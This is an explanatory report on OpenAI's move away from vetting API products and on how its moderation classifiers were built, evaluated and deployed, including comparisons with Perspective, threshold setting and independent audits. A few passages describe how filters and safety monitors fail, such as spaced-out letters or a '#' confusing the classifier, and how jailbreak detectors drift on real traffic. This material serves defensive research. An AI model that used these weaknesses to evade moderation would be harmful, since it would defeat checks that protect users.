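OpenAI explained its decision the following March, when it included the change in a wider announcement for developers. In TechCrunch's *Addressing criticism, OpenAI will no longer use customer data*, a spokesperson said that the company had approved the overwhelming majority of applications and that its monitoring had improved significantly within a year. TechCrunch also gave a commercial reason. OpenAI was under pressure to make a profit and reportedly expected revenue of $200 million in 2023, and an automated system would let it admit far more products.

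Scale was probably the strongest of these reasons. The 300 or so applications in use by March 2021 had appeared over nine months, or little more than one a day. A few reviewers could handle that rate, even counting rejections and resubmissions. But tens of thousands of developers were already building on the API, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps*, and reviewing a product from each would have required many more reviewers or much longer waits.

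The high approval rate is weak evidence that the reviews were unnecessary. Developers read the guidelines before applying and could adjust their products to fit. Some applicants whom OpenAI rejected would have returned with a safer design and been counted as approvals, and people who planned to send spam had good reason not to apply. But a dishonest applicant could describe a harmless product and build a harmful one, so the reviews were better at correcting careless developers than at stopping malicious ones. OpenAI gave no figures that would let outsiders compare the improved monitoring with the reviews it replaced.

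Developers had mixed feelings about the change. In *New Open AI App Review Process*, one recalled long delays under the old system, despite the promise of an answer in two days. Another worried about spending months on a product and learning only after launch that they had misunderstood the rules. The old system only partly prevented this, because developers had to build a good part of the product to make the required video of a working application before they could get an answer.

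### Losing sight of the purpose

OpenAI had learned from the reviews what each product was for, which is often unclear from the text alone. Suppose an account generates hundreds of messages in which a bank's security department asks customers to confirm their details. A bank may be using them to train its staff to recognise fraud, or a gang may be planning to send them to pensioners. A reviewer would have asked who was going to receive the messages. The gang could have lied, but OpenAI could then have compared its answer with the account's later traffic. Loan offers, for example, are more suspicious from an account registered as a homework helper than from one with no stated purpose.

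In January 2024 a company called Delphi used OpenAI's technology to build a voice bot imitating Dean Phillips, a Democratic presidential candidate, for a political action committee that supported him. OpenAI's policy prohibited political campaigning, but the company removed Delphi's account only after The Washington Post wrote about the bot. Spectrum News' *OpenAI suspends company over Dean Phillips voice bot* (2024) quotes OpenAI's claim that the developer was "knowingly violating" the policy, while Delphi said it had mistakenly thought the bot was acceptable. Under the old system of approving applications before launch, a reviewer who saw that the customer was a political committee could have refused the product before any voter spoke to it, whether or not Delphi had understood the policy.

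Many of the old conditions for approval are now only advice. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* still recommends that developers have a person check outputs, make users log in and limit the length of inputs and outputs. In October 2022 developers had to send an end-user ID, which is now an optional "safety identifier". Some companies that resell the models are stricter. Databricks' *OpenAI mitigation requirements* requires customers to authenticate or log their users if their applications are open to outsiders. It also requires human review of generated code before it goes into production.

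### Approval returns for the riskiest uses

In 2025 and 2026, providers were again asking some customers to explain their intended use in advance. OpenAI did so for national security work, and Anthropic for security researchers who wanted its safeguards adjusted. Most customers no longer need permission to launch, as every product did in 2020, and reviewers focus on the few requests where the purpose matters most.

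Identity checks have also returned, this time for individuals. A revision of Anthropic's privacy policy that took effect on 8 July 2026 allows the company to ask consumers to verify their age or identity, which can involve a government document and a face scan. Techzine linked the change to events in June, when the US government barred foreign users from Anthropic's most advanced models and the company withdrew those models from all users because it could not immediately tell who was foreign. The revision does not cover business or API customers, the group that OpenAI once vetted most closely. A passport can show that a user is an adult or lives in a permitted country, and checking it makes it harder for someone to return under a new name after a ban. It does not show what the person intends to do with the model.

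## Building a moderation classifier

OpenAI released its Moderation endpoint, which checks text automatically, three months before it stopped vetting products in November 2022. By then, Markov and colleagues had described how they built the classifier behind it. They defined categories, had people label examples, searched real traffic for rare examples, trained the model, and then looked for things it had learned wrongly.

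### Earlier filters

Before August 2022, OpenAI gave developers a cruder filter, a language model called content-filter-alpha. *Content-Filter JS code* shows how developers used it. Their software placed a marker before the text to be checked and the word "Label:" after it, then had the model generate one token, which was 0 for safe, 1 for sensitive or 2 for unsafe. The one-token limit applied only to this separate request to the filter. In *Applying the content filter*, a founder who had to block texts labelled 2 worried that it would also limit their own product to one-word answers.

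The developer's code included a correction for false alarms. In a version shared in *Get warning level of text from GPT-3* (robgon-art, 2021), a 2 counted only if the model gave it a log-probability of at least −0.355, or a probability of about 70%. Otherwise the software used whichever of 0 and 1 was more probable. This did not always help. In *Content filter and logprobs labelling a bunch of animal names*, Osho complained about a harmless text that denied that the words for mouse, bird, deer and sheep were the same in Japanese as in English. The filter labelled it 2 with a probability of 70.16%, just above the cut-off of 70.12%. OpenAI explained in a reply to Giada in *How does the content filter work?* that it had built the filter to err on the side of caution.

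The single scale was a bigger weakness. A history tutor can tolerate descriptions of battles but not pornography, and a label of 2 could apply to either.

Perspective API, launched in 2017 by Google's Jigsaw unit, already gave separate scores for attributes such as insults, threats and attacks on identity. Publishers and platforms used it to moderate readers' comments, and SalesTechStar's *Google's Jigsaw Announces Toxicity-Reducing API Perspective* reported that the API had reached 500 million requests a day. Its main attribute, toxicity, covers rude or unreasonable comments that are likely to drive people out of a discussion. That definition suits newspaper comments better than the output of a language model, which might describe methods of suicide in polite language.

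### Categories and severity levels

Markov and colleagues defined five categories and divided three of them by severity. They also specified some related content that should not count.

| Category | Undesired content, from less to more severe | Related content that does not count |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | Erotic content; acts that could be illegal in real life; anything sexual involving minors | Medical and sex-education material |
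| Hate | Derogatory stereotypes or support for hateful statements; threats and calls for violence against a group | Neutral mentions of a group; hate speech quoted in order to comment on it |
| Violence | Threats or support for violence; extremely graphic violence | Neutral descriptions in context |
| Self-harm | Graphic descriptions or support (no levels) | None listed |
| Harassment | Text that could torment or annoy people, or make harassment likelier (no levels) | None listed |

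The classifier predicts eight labels: the five categories, plus the most severe level of sexual content, hate and violence. A developer can therefore treat a call to kill the members of a group differently from a claim that they are dishonest. The levels also reduced disagreement among labellers by settling many borderline cases. At launch the endpoint omitted only the harassment label, which OpenAI was still improving.

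Any such taxonomy has to ignore some context. "I will kill you" counts as violence even though it might be a line from a thriller. The researchers accepted this because they wanted one taxonomy for many uses. They also acknowledged that the taxonomy fitted American data best, and their definition of an illegal sexual act roughly followed US law.

### Labels and audits

This kind of classifier is trained only on texts and the labels people have given them, not on the written definitions, so it learns an inconsistent rule if the labels are inconsistent. OpenAI used outside annotators and had its own staff audit their work. The two groups met regularly to discuss ambiguous cases and disagreements, and the researchers then added examples and sharper definitions to the annotators' instructions.

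The rate at which annotators and auditors agree is a poor measure of accuracy on rare content. If 0.04% of prompts involve self-harm, an annotator who marks everything as harmless will agree with a perfect auditor 99.96% of the time. So for each category, the auditors took 10 random texts that annotators had labelled as undesired and 10 that the current model scored above 50%. The first group shows what annotators wrongly flagged, and the second shows some of what they missed. From these the auditors calculated an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either is low. Twenty texts can reveal only large problems, but the separate scores for each category showed which part of the instructions an annotator needed to relearn.

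The researchers also used models to find wrong labels. They split the training data in half, trained a model on each half, and had each model score the other half. They flagged texts where the model's prediction disagreed with the label, then audited a random portion of them. If more than 30% of the audited texts had wrong labels, they sent all the flagged texts back for relabelling.

### Finding rare examples in real traffic

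Labeling more random prompts produces few useful examples, because nearly all prompts are harmless. On average, 2,000 random prompts would include fewer than one about self-harm. The solution was active learning, in which the current version of the model helps choose what people label next.

OpenAI first took a large random sample of its traffic, masked personal information and scored every text with the latest classifier. It then chose texts for labelling in three ways:

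- It took some at random, so that the training data still partly resembled real traffic.
- It took some at random from those that scored above a threshold in a category, because these were likely to be undesired.
- It took some whose scores were closest to 0.5, where the model was least certain.

Finally, it weighted each group of texts by the square root of its size so that no single source dominated the mixture. If one customer accounted for 10,000 of the chosen texts and another for 100, their weights would be 100 and 10, so the larger customer would count ten times as much as the smaller one instead of a hundred times.

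The researchers tested active learning against purely random selection. Each test began with 6,000 labelled public texts and ran for three rounds. In each round they trained a model, scored 500,000 production texts, and chose about 2,000 for labelling. About 40% of the actively chosen texts had at least one undesired label, compared with 3.4% of the random ones. Active learning increased the share of texts in each category by a factor of 10 (sexual content involving minors) to 22 (hateful threats). For self-harm the share rose from 0.09% to 1.85%, or from about 2 texts in 2,000 to 37.

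The shares of random texts with self-harm and hateful threats were roughly twice the 0.04% and 0.017% that OpenAI found in user prompts. The counts may be too small for a precise comparison, since the 0.03% of random texts with hateful threats would be only about two texts in 6,000.

Active learning tends to miss any kind of harmful text that the classifier scores near zero, because such text is in neither the high-scoring nor the uncertain selection. Only the random selection can include it, and at these base rates it rarely will. Synthetic examples and deliberate attempts to fool the model can supply some of the missing examples.

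### Area under the precision-recall curve

Markov and colleagues compared classifiers using the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which does not require choosing a threshold first. To compute it, one lowers the threshold step by step through the test texts' scores, records precision and recall at each step, and plots precision against recall. The area under the resulting curve is at most 1.

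Suppose that two of ten texts are undesired and the classifier ranks them first and fourth. Flagging only the top text catches the first at a precision of 1.0. Catching the second requires flagging four texts, which lowers precision to 0.5. The average of the two, 0.75, is a common estimate of the area under the precision-recall curve. A classifier that ranks texts at random gets an area roughly equal to the base rate, so a score of 0.06 can be far better than chance for a very rare category and still be useless in practice. Scores from test sets with different base rates are also hard to compare.

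### Synthetic and public data

OpenAI needed some examples before active learning could start, but public datasets had little on self-harm or graphic violence, so it generated texts with GPT-3. One prompt requested a forum post about cutting, told by a teenage girl about a friend, with some spelling errors and the word "camera", but without the phrase "self-harm". A program filled in these details at random to vary the texts. For categories that stayed rare after several rounds, OpenAI gave GPT-3 real undesired texts as examples and sent its output to annotators.

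They also used synthetic text to correct a bias. An early version classified the phrase "black women." as hateful with high confidence. The researchers wrote templates such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled the gap either with a group of people, which made the sentence hateful, or with something like "black blanket", which made it harmless. The model can learn from such pairs that neither the insult nor the name of the group is enough to make a sentence hateful. Adding 69,000 curated examples raised the AUPRC for hate from 0.417 to 0.551. But performance fell when the researchers added unchecked synthetic text amounting to twice their labelled dataset.

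Public datasets consist largely of short posts from sites such as Twitter and Wikipedia, while the texts that customers sent to OpenAI were much longer and often included several worked examples. A model trained on tweets can rely on features that only tweets have. The researchers tried to prevent this with domain-adversarial training, which trains the model to represent public and production texts similarly.

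The method has three parts. A feature extractor, $f_z$, turns each text into a list of numbers. A classifier, $f_c$, uses those numbers to predict the categories. A critic, $f_d$, turns the same numbers into a single score and tries to make the average score for public texts ($D_s$) differ as much as possible from the average for production texts ($D_t$). The difference is

$$L_d = \left| \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_s} f_d(f_z(x)) - \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_t} f_d(f_z(x)) \right|$$

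where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over the texts. The whole system solves

$$\min_{\theta_z,\,\theta_c} \left\{ L_c + \lambda \max_{\theta_d} L_d \right\}$$

Here $L_c$ is the ordinary classification error, and the three $\theta$s are the adjustable weights of the extractor, classifier and critic. The critic maximises the difference while the extractor minimises it, so the extractor gradually drops information that reveals a text's source, but it must keep what the classifier needs. The researchers set $\lambda$ to 0.01 and kept each of the critic's weights between −0.01 and 0.01, because otherwise the critic could increase the difference just by scaling up its scores. With that limit, the difference approximates the Wasserstein distance, a measure of how far one set of points must be moved to turn it into the other.

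The method doesn't need labels for the production texts, which makes it attractive at the start of a project. The researchers tried it with three training sets: about 90,000 public texts, the same texts plus the 69,000 synthetic ones, and the public and synthetic texts plus 60,000 labelled production texts. Each cell in the table gives the AUPRC on production traffic without and then with domain-adversarial training.

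| Category | Public | Public and synthetic | Public, synthetic and production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.698 / 0.730 | 0.726 / 0.745 | 0.943 / 0.939 |
| Hate | 0.417 / 0.491 | 0.551 / 0.476 | 0.843 / 0.818 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 / 0.281 | 0.086 / 0.296 | 0.621 / 0.632 |
| Graphic violence | 0.165 / 0.453 | 0.093 / 0.507 | 0.443 / 0.533 |

Domain-adversarial training helped a lot when there were no labelled production texts, especially for self-harm. But adding labelled production texts helped far more, raising the self-harm score from 0.086 to 0.621 without adversarial training. With those texts, adversarial training still improved the results for graphic violence but slightly hurt those for hate. The figures for rare categories may be unreliable, because the test set had about 5,500 production texts and a random sample of that size would include only about five on self-harm.

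The results favour companies that already have customers. A newcomer with only public data would have built a very poor self-harm detector, even with good engineers. OpenAI got its data by asking customers for consent and letting them opt out. But these customers were developers, and the end users who wrote the texts did not necessarily consent.

### The model and its mistakes

The researchers built the classifier from a small GPT model. They replaced its last layer, which normally gives a probability for each possible next token, with eight small networks, one for each label. Each network reduces the model's internal representation of the text to 256 numbers and then to a single score. They found that separate networks caused less interference between labels than one network with eight outputs, and needed fewer parameters. A text can score highly on several labels at once, as a hateful threat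 should. The researchers fine-tuned the model for up to three passes over the data. The classifier can produce only scores, so there is little risk that it will reveal the private texts it was trained on.

A classifier can score well on average and still have learned a bad rule. The phrase "all immigrants." appeared in 21 training examples from one public dataset, of which 17 were hateful, and some versions of the model treated the phrase itself as hate. To find such cases, the researchers removed tokens from each training text one at a time until the model's score fell below 0.8, which revealed the words the score depended on. On average this cut a text from 722 characters to 16. Other companies' classifiers and keyword lists indicated that about 97% of the remaining fragments were unsafe. This is only partly reassuring, because a model that flagged every slur would also pass this check,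 even if it wrongly flagged a historian quoting one.

The researchers read the other 3% themselves. In some cases the score depended on punctuation, and in others the model seemed to have memorised the example. It also handled disguised spelling badly. When someone put spaces between the letters of an insult, the model could base its decision on the last two letters. Staff who tried to fool the model before release found that it could rate "I hate black cats!" as hate, and that a "#" raised the hate score, probably because so many of the hateful examples were tweets. The researchers responded by adding templates and changing the mix of public texts.

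The researchers acknowledged that the word "gay" could still raise the hate score and "her" the sexual score. Such errors affect some groups more than others, since a support group for gay teenagers would have more harmless messages flagged than a chess club. Only about 5% of the training texts were in languages other than English, and the researchers had not rigorously tested the model in those languages.

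### The comparison with Perspective

Markov and colleagues compared their classifier with Perspective on their own public test set and several outside datasets, including comments that Jigsaw had collected and labelled, tweets from the TweetEval benchmark, and posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. The table gives AUPRC. An asterisk marks scores for which the researchers approximated a label because the system had no exact equivalent.

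| Test set and label | Perspective | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: hate | 0.691 | 0.797 |
| OpenAI: violence | 0.520 | 0.737 |
| OpenAI: sexual | 0.871* | 0.970 |
| Jigsaw: toxic | 0.977 | 0.930* |
| Jigsaw: obscene | 0.950 | 0.835* |
| Jigsaw: threat | 0.749 | 0.614* |
| Jigsaw: insult | 0.881 | 0.855 |
| Jigsaw: identity hate | 0.664 | 0.689 |
| TweetEval: hate | 0.596 | 0.647 |
| TweetEval: offensive | 0.792* | 0.702* |
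| Stormfront: hate | 0.875 | 0.905 |

OpenAI's classifier did better on OpenAI's labels, but Perspective did better in four of the five comparisons on Jigsaw's, even though OpenAI had trained its classifier on half of Jigsaw's training data. Mismatched labels explain much of this. OpenAI's classifier has no score for "toxic", so the researchers used its harassment score. Perspective has no direct equivalent of OpenAI's sexual category, so they used the highest of its scores for sexually explicit text, profanity and flirtation. A profane comment with no sexual content would therefore count as a false positive for Perspective in that category.

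The fairest tests are the two hate datasets that neither company had labelled and that OpenAI had not trained on. OpenAI's classifier scored higher on both, by 0.05 on TweetEval and 0.03 on Stormfront, though the Stormfront set has only 478 posts, so that difference could be due to chance. These results support a modest advantage in detecting hate but provide little evidence about which system was better overall. A developer would have learned more by labelling a few hundred texts from their own product and testing both systems on them.

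### What the categories leave out

None of the eight labels covers fraud, spam, malware or influence operations, although OpenAI's usage rules prohibited them. A phishing email is usually polite, so it would score low for hate, violence, sex, self-harm and harassment, as would 300 comments about a road bypass from invented residents.

Extra categories would do little against spam and influence operations, which often can't be recognised from a single text. But a specialist can often recognise malware from the code alone, so a classifier could in principle learn to detect it. OpenAI began with kinds of content that other moderation systems already handled and that could embarrass a customer whose chatbot produced them. Markov and colleagues advertised the endpoint as a way to reduce the chance of products saying the wrong thing, which is a different problem from fraud, where the user wants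 the model to work as intended.

The endpoint's categories also suited platforms outside the API where people write to each other. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI improves its AI-powered content filter and makes it free to use* (2022) reported that NGL, an anonymous messaging service popular with young people, used the endpoint to detect bullying. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI charged for such third-party traffic, although OpenAI's announcement described it as unsupported.

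### The 2024 model

OpenAI replaced the classifier in September 2024 with one based on GPT-4o, a much more capable model that also accepts images. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) describes two new categories. "Illicit" covers advice on committing wrongdoing, such as shoplifting, and "illicit/violent" covers advice on committing violent acts. The classifier now has 13 categories, partly because OpenAI divided self-harm into general content, stated intent and instructions. Six of the 13 work on images.

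The new categories fill only part of the gap. Instructions for writing a phishing email count as illicit advice, but the email itself does not, because it contains no advice. There is still no category for spam or political deception. OpenAI now runs other safety classifiers and cybersecurity checks on its own traffic, separate from the endpoint it offers developers.

The most obvious improvement was in multilingual performance. In OpenAI's internal test of 40 languages, the new model scored 42% higher on average than its predecessor and improved in 98% of them. Its AUPRC was 6.4 times as high for Telugu and 5.6 times as high for Bengali. In Spanish, German, Chinese and several other languages, it did better than the old model had done in English. Gains this large also show how weakly the old model had protected people who wrote in Telugu. OpenAI also calibrated the scores to represent probabilities,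 so about 80% of texts that score 0.8 for violence should be violent.

OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) later gave results for each category from tests run when the model came out. Compared with the 2022 figures on public test data, AUPRC rose from 0.619 to 0.832 for harassment and from 0.606 to 0.822 for graphic violence. It fell slightly for hate, from 0.797 to 0.790, and for hateful threats, from 0.727 to 0.711. The comparison is rough, since OpenAI must have added or changed labels to test the illicit categories, but a much stronger underlying model apparently did not improve results on hate.

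Disagreement among people may be part of the reason. Markov and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Waseem in which researchers, amateurs and expert annotators agreed on only 14% of hate-speech labels. If people disagree that often, even an ideal classifier will seem to make many mistakes. A majority vote among annotators can also override the view of the group that the text attacks.

### Classifiers that read the policy

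A trained classifier is slow to change. If a provider decides that quoting a slur in a news report is acceptable, annotators have to relabel examples and engineers must then retrain the model. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that take a written policy as input along with each text, so a developer can change a rule by editing the policy. The model generates written reasoning about how the policy applies and then gives a verdict. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) suggests that a gaming forum could write a rule about posts on cheating, or a product-review site could write one about fake reviews.

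OpenAI first built such a system, called Safety Reasoner, for its own use. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its judgement matched that of human experts. The open models, which anyone can download, have about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compared the two models with Safety Reasoner, GPT-5 in its reasoning mode, and the general-purpose model that OpenAI used to make the larger one. In the first test, a model received several policies at once and got credit for a text only if it classified the text correctly under every policy. The other two columns give F1 scores on the 2022 moderation dataset and on ToxicChat, a public set of messages to a chatbot.

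| Model | All policies correct | 2022 dataset | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5 (reasoning) | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, before training to apply policies | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

The figures in the first column are low partly because a model must get every policy right to score. A model that was right 90% of the time on each of seven unrelated policies would get all seven right only 48% of the time. The special training raised the larger model's score on multiple policies by almost 14 points. On the two older tests it added less than 3 points, and the model six times as large did no better than the small one. OpenAI labelled the first test itself and did not publish it, so outsiders cannot check the most favourable result.

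OpenAI admits that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform its safety reasoning models, and that these models are too slow and expensive to run on everything. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, it therefore uses small, high-recall classifiers internally to pick out relevant texts, and Safety Reasoner examines only those. Even so, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing power in some recent launches. The written reasoning can help a developer find an ambiguous clause, but OpenAI warns that it may include invented content that doesn't reflect the policy, so a moderator who has to justify a decision cannot simply quote it.

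### Moderation models in late 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI still offered its general model from 2024 free of charge. According to toddviola (2025), OpenAI had shut off access to the older text-only models in October 2025. The 2024 model does not classify audio, and its category for sexual content involving minors works only on text. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI added a separate classifier for images of child sexual abuse, which only approved organisations can use (OpenAI, *Changelog*, 2026). The classifier helps them decide which images people should review first and gives a separate signal for images that appear to be AI-generated.

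Other developers have extended the policy-reading approach. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) presents an open model that applies a custom policy to both text and images, in several languages. By comparison, gpt-oss-safeguard reads only text. The Nemotron model is small enough to run on modest hardware, and users can have it explain its reasoning before it gives a verdict.

A long policy can make each check take a lot of computation. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tested various models on the rules of Bluesky, a social network. One model, shieldstral, answers a single question at a time, so the researchers ran it ten times for each post, once for each kind of harm, with the full policy each time. They counted a post as safe if all ten scores were below 0.5, and otherwise gave it the label with the highest score. A classifier with a separate output for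 each category, like OpenAI's from 2022, needs only one pass.

Perspective will close on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes this to advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool, and offers no help with moving to another service. Publishers who have spent years adjusting their moderation to Perspective's scores will have to redo that work, because a 0.8 for toxicity from Perspective does not mean the same as a 0.8 for harassment from OpenAI.

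## Setting thresholds and placing the filter in a product

A moderation classifier only returns scores. The developer decides which texts to score, how high a score must be for the product to act, and what action it takes. OpenAI has left most of these decisions to its customers.

### What the endpoint returns

According to OpenAI's 2026 guide, the Moderation endpoint returns four fields when a developer sends it text or an image. The first, "flagged", is true or false. The second gives a true or false value for each category, the third gives each category a score between 0 and 1, and the fourth shows whether a category applied to the text, the image or both. In the guide's example, a frame from a war film scores above 0.8 for violence. A film archive would keep that frame even though a children's app would hide it.

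The simplest design acts only on "flagged", which means accepting OpenAI's thresholds. OpenAI published results for each category in June 2026 but recommended no thresholds, so developers who want different ones have little guidance. Setting custom thresholds can also disable other parts of the filter. *OpenAI Moderation Guardrails* documents a gateway, a program that passes traffic between an application and a model, in which an administrator can list a blocking threshold for each category. According to the same document, the gateway then ignores every category missing from the list, even if OpenAI flags the text. For example, an administrator who sets only a strict threshold for self-harm turns off the filter for hate.

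### Scoring the prompt, the answer or both

Scoring the prompt lets a product like the homework helper respond before the model runs, but it misses bad answers to harmless prompts. Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021) describes players of AI Dungeon, a text game built on OpenAI's models, who tried to mount a dragon and found that the story turned sexual. Scoring the answer can catch this. Scoring both catches more, but it also produces more false positives. If each check has a 1% false-positive rate and the errors are independent, the filter will flag about 2% of harmless exchanges.

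In 2026 a developer can get both sets of scores without a separate call by adding a moderation setting to the request for an answer. The model writes its answer whatever the scores are, so the developer's software has to check them before it shows the answer or acts on it. A developer who wants to intercept a message about suicide before the model replies still needs a separate check.

Many chat products stream their answers, displaying the words as the model produces them. With OpenAI's combined method, the scores arrive only after the model has finished, when the user may have read the whole answer. The developer can hold the answer back until the scores arrive, which makes the product feel slower, or show it immediately and delete it if the score is high. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, runs its own filter on streamed answers and cuts an answer off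 when the filter detects prohibited content.

The combined method scores what the model sends to outside tools and what they return, if these appear in the conversation, but not the tools' names or descriptions. A refusal can trigger a flag because it discusses the harmful subject, so a product that blocks every flagged answer will sometimes block a good refusal. If the check fails, the developer gets an error instead of a score and has to choose between showing an unchecked answer and showing none. Microsoft made that choice for its customers, so when its filter is down or too slow, the request goes through unfiltered, with an error message that the developer's software can look for.

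### Blocking, warning, logging and human review

A product's response to a flag should depend on how often the flags are right. The table uses the earlier example of a million prompts, 400 of them harmful (a base rate of 0.04%), and a classifier that catches 90% of the harmful prompts. It assumes that a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each flag.

| | False-positive rate of 1% | False-positive rate of 0.1% |
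|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts caught | 360 | 360 |
| Harmless prompts flagged | 9,996 | about 1,000 |
| Precision | 3.5% | 26% |
| Time to review all flags | 86 hours | 11 hours |

For a base rate $b$, recall $r$ and false-positive rate $f$,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{rb}{rb + f(1-b)}$$

When $b$ is this small, the share of flags that are correct depends mostly on $f$. For nine out of ten flags to be correct at 90% recall, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one harmless prompt in 25,000.

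If the product blocked every flagged prompt at the 1% setting, it would block about 28 harmless prompts for each harmful one. That may be acceptable if the user only sees a helpline number or a request to rephrase. Closing accounts automatically would be indefensible even at the 0.1% setting, where nearly three in four flags would be wrong. At a false-positive rate of 1%, someone who sends 100 harmless prompts has a 63% chance of at least one false flag if errors are independent. Real errors cluster around certain subjects, so a nurse or a crime novelist will probably get many more false flags than someone who asks about recipes.

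Human review makes sense for any serious consequence, and OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, "not as an automatic blocking decision". A developer with few staff can let software handle the clear cases and have people review only texts that score near the threshold, a mixed design that *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) describes. This takes less staff time, but nobody checks for mistakes in texts that score far from the threshold. Reviewers can also come to trust the score too much and approve whatever the software suggests.

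Logging a flag without acting on it does the user no immediate harm and leaves a record that someone can later search for patterns. A warning also does little harm and may be enough for a person who didn't know the rule, but it shows a determined user which wordings get through.

The same classifier's flags are much more often correct where abuse is common. If 7% of prompts were harmful, 87% of its flags would be correct at the 1% setting, and on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts the figure would be 99%. *SITO* (2026), an audit of a commercial service that screens messages for fraud and abuse, warns about this gap between balanced tests and what a moderator sees. Its examples of harmless messages that such a service might flag include a bank's fraud warning and a victim's account of a past scam.

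### Choosing a threshold for each category

The right threshold depends on the relative cost of the two kinds of error. Suppose that the scores are accurate probabilities, that missing a harmful text costs $M$, and that acting on a harmless one costs $F$. Acting on a text with score $p$ is worthwhile when the expected cost of ignoring it, $pM$, exceeds the expected cost of acting wrongly, $(1-p)F$, which happens when

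$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

The homework company might decide that missing a pupil's message about suicide is 99 times as bad as showing the helpline number unnecessarily, in which case its threshold for self-harm should be 0.01. Violence needs a different threshold. The company might decide that blocking a lesson on the Battle of the Somme is three times as bad as letting through a gory joke, which gives a threshold of 0.75. A single category can also have several thresholds, because showing a helpline number by mistake does far less harm than suspending a pupil's login by mistake.

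OpenAI has tried to make its scores usable in this way. When it calibrated them in 2024, it said they would be significantly more consistent across future versions. But in its current guide, OpenAI warns that custom thresholds may need recalibrating when it upgrades the model.

A threshold calibrated on one kind of text may not hold on another. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) tested detectors that look inside a model for signs of a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around the model's training. It used 200 curated prompts to set a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless traffic. The false-positive rate stayed close to 5% on other prompts from the same collection but rose above 5% on prompts from real users, which tended to score higher. Thresholds set on one collection of real conversations carried over better to another, though not exactly.

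*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) measured the shift between two such collections. The researchers set each of five monitors, including gpt-oss-safeguard, to flag 1% of 10,000 apparently harmless opening messages from WildChat. At the same thresholds, the monitors flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of a similar sample from LMSYS-Chat-1M. In the example above, a rise in the false-positive rate from 1% to 3% would cut precision from 3.5% to 1.2%.

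A developer can avoid much of this problem by testing on the product's own traffic. At a base rate of 0.04%, nearly every prompt is harmless, so the share that a threshold flags is close to its false-positive rate, and the developer can estimate that rate without labeling any prompts. If a threshold flags 100 of 10,000 past prompts, at most about four of those 100 are harmful. Recall is much harder to measure, because it takes hundreds of harmful examples and the 10,000 prompts contain about four.

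Changing the threshold has little effect on some newer classifiers. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compared a model that writes out its reasoning before a verdict with one that only assigns a label. The reasoning model put 99.8% of its scores at 0 or 1, so thresholds of 0.3 and 0.7 gave almost the same result. Limiting false positives to 1% left it with only about a tenth of its recall. The label-only model's scores were spread out and close to true probabilities. A developer who chooses a reasoning classifier because it can apply a written policy may be unable to adjust its strictness gradually.

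### Independent audits

For *ToxicChat*, an early outside test, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) collected 10,166 prompts that people had typed into a public demonstration of Vicuna, an open chatbot, in March and April 2023. Four researchers set aside the prompts that Perspective scored as almost certainly harmless and labelled the rest. They judged 7.1% of the whole collection toxic. OpenAI's endpoint, with its default flag, had a precision of 84.3% and a recall of 11.7%, so it missed about 88 of every 100 toxic prompts. Perspective, at its recommended threshold of 0.7, missed about 97.

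Much of the trouble came from the difference between chatbots and social media. Chatbot users tend to ask politely for offensive text rather than insult anyone directly, and a classifier trained largely on posts and comments may not recognise such requests. A small model that Lin and colleagues trained on half of their own data reached 68.7% recall on the other half, with a precision of 75.9%. The default thresholds also contributed, since prompts that the commercial services scored higher were generally more likely to be toxic. The researchers also defined toxicity differently from OpenAI, so some of the "missed" prompts may have been outside the endpoint's categories.

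Lin and colleagues also tested whether the chatbot's answer helps to identify a toxic prompt. Adding the answer to the prompt raised the F1 score from 72.1% to 72.6%, not a significant difference. This result is not a reason to skip scoring answers, because the labels concerned the user's prompt, and an answer can be harmful when the prompt is not.

*Lost in Moderation* is a much larger study. Hartmann and colleagues sent about five million queries to five commercial services between March and August 2024, shortly before OpenAI replaced its classifier. They used four public datasets, each with equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts. The table shows results for two of them. Civil Comments consists of long comments from readers, in which the hate is mostly explicit, and the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) focuses on implied hate and stereotypes. Each cell gives the share of harmless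 texts flagged, then the share of hateful texts missed.

| Service | Civil Comments | SBIC |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% / 8.1% | 12.9% / 25.1% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% / 1.8% | 50.3% / 22.4% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 20.4% / 28.1% | 32.0% / 42.0% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1% / 25.6% | 9.0% / 53.4% |
| Perspective | 3.3% / 20.9% | 21.8% / 55.0% |

Perspective had an advantage on Civil Comments, because Jigsaw published both. OpenAI's moderation endpoint and Perspective each missed more than half of the implied hate in SBIC. If the endpoint's error rates on Civil Comments held on a forum where one comment in a hundred was hateful, about 4% of its flags would be correct.

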